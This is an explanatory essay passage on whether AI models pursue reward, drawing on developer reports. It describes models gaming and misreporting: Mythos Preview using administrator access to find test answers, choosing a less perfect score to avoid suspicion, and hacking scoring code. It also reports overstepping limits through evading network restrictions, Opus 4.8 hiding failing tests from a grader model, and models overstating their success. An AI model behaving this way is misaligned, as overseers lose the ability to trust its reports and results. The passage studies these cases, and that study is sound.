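Mythos Preview had to train a predictive model and submit its predictions for a test set. It used administrator access to find the correct answers and the scoring code, then prepared several sets of predictions. The first had an error close to 0, the second 0.89 and the third 3.71. Mythos Preview wrote that the first "would look suspicious if anyone checks", and submitted the second.

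The model chose a less accurate answer without giving up any reward, because the task was pass or fail and it expected all three answers to pass. Suppose a pass is worth 1, and the model thinks a reviewer is 20 per cent likely to reject the near-perfect answer as a cheat but only 2 per cent likely to reject the second. The near-perfect answer is then worth 0.8 and the second 0.98. On this reasoning, the third answer should have been safer still. But the model had also noted that a lower error might look impressive in the logs, so perhaps it was weighing that against the risk of rejection.

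Anthropic doesn't consider this a central example of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test, because the model was apparently trying to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than hide its abilities. The evidence about its motives is also hard to interpret. The scoring code included a comment that it would be interesting to observe whether models used this exploit, and the model took that as a possible sign that the exploit was allowed.

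### Models that decline to cheat

The same review did find cases of Mythos Preview turning down a higher score. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and flag apparent refusals, deliberate inaccuracy or other odd behaviour. Researchers then read the roughly 20 transcripts it had flagged most strongly. In four of them, Mythos Preview found a way to cheat, decided against it on ethical grounds and submitted an answer that scored worse, in some cases zero. In two others, the model deliberated in the same way and then cheated, and in two more it hacked the scoring system to always return a perfect score.

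These counts don't give a rate. The search partly targeted refusals and low effort, so it was more likely to pick up a model that discussed a loophole at length than one that left it unused without comment. To calculate a rate, someone would have to count every attempt in which the model noticed a higher-scoring exploit. If there were 50 of these and the model used the exploit in 10, it would have declined 80 per cent of the time.

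Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview tried to cheat in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes by getting round network restrictions to download data that would let it shortcut the task. It succeeded in about 0.01 per cent of episodes. But most of the remaining episodes may have offered no opportunity to cheat this way, so they can't be counted as cases where the model chose not to.

Mythos Preview's zero-scoring attempts are the best candidates for a frontier model knowingly choosing the less rewarding option. It apparently had a passing answer within reach and knew that the honest one would score worse. A defender of the maximising claim can reply that it expected to be caught and punished for cheating. Models do sometimes obey because they are being watched. In one of OpenAI's examples, o3 considered using code for its calculations despite instructions not to, then decided to obey because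 overseers could see what it did. Mythos Preview gave ethical reasons instead, but a model's stated reasons may not be why it acted. Researchers could test this by convincing it that nobody would check, giving it the same loophole, and seeing whether it still declined.

Even if it did, reward could still explain where the scruple came from. If earlier training rewarded honest work and penalised cheating, it may have produced a model that refuses to cheat regardless of how cheating would be scored. This would be the machine version of Garson's reinforcement hedonism.

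### When there is no reward to get

When a person asks a model for a recipe or a bug fix, there is usually no reward to maximise, because no training process scores the answer or changes the network. The model could still act as though someone were scoring it. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal conversations with its coding tool Codex, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. In the confirmed cases, the model never showed awareness that it was in real use.

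Models are sometimes graded during use as well as in training. In one set-up that Anthropic used internally, a second language model decided whether Opus 4.8 had finished a task. The second model could see only the most recent part of the transcript, and it kept sending Opus 4.8 back because some tests were failing. Opus 4.8 read the script that controlled this check and decided that the failing tests didn't reflect the quality of its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and generated large amounts of clean output to push the earlier failures out of view. A model might do this because it was trained to please graders, or because it just wanted to finish and thought the grader was wrong. Anthropic describes such cases as very rare.

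The forum post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Many users complain that models exaggerate how well a task has gone. The post's author finds it easy to get Claude Opus to recognise that he dislikes this, but nearly impossible to get it to stop. A model flexibly pursuing his approval would change its behaviour once it knew what he liked. Claude Opus behaves more like Adams's well-practised rats, which kept pressing the lever after they had learned to avoid the pellets.

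One of the metagaming study's researchers objected in the comments that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, citing Højmark and colleagues' results. The post's author replied that he already accepted this, and that a model's behaviour depends on the context. A model could easily be flexible in tasks that resemble its training and act out of habit elsewhere.

Another commenter suggested that much of the models' ordinary helpfulness also comes from training by reward, but with prompts that look like real work and graders whose scoring is too complicated to predict. The easiest way for a model to score well may then be to do what the user asked.
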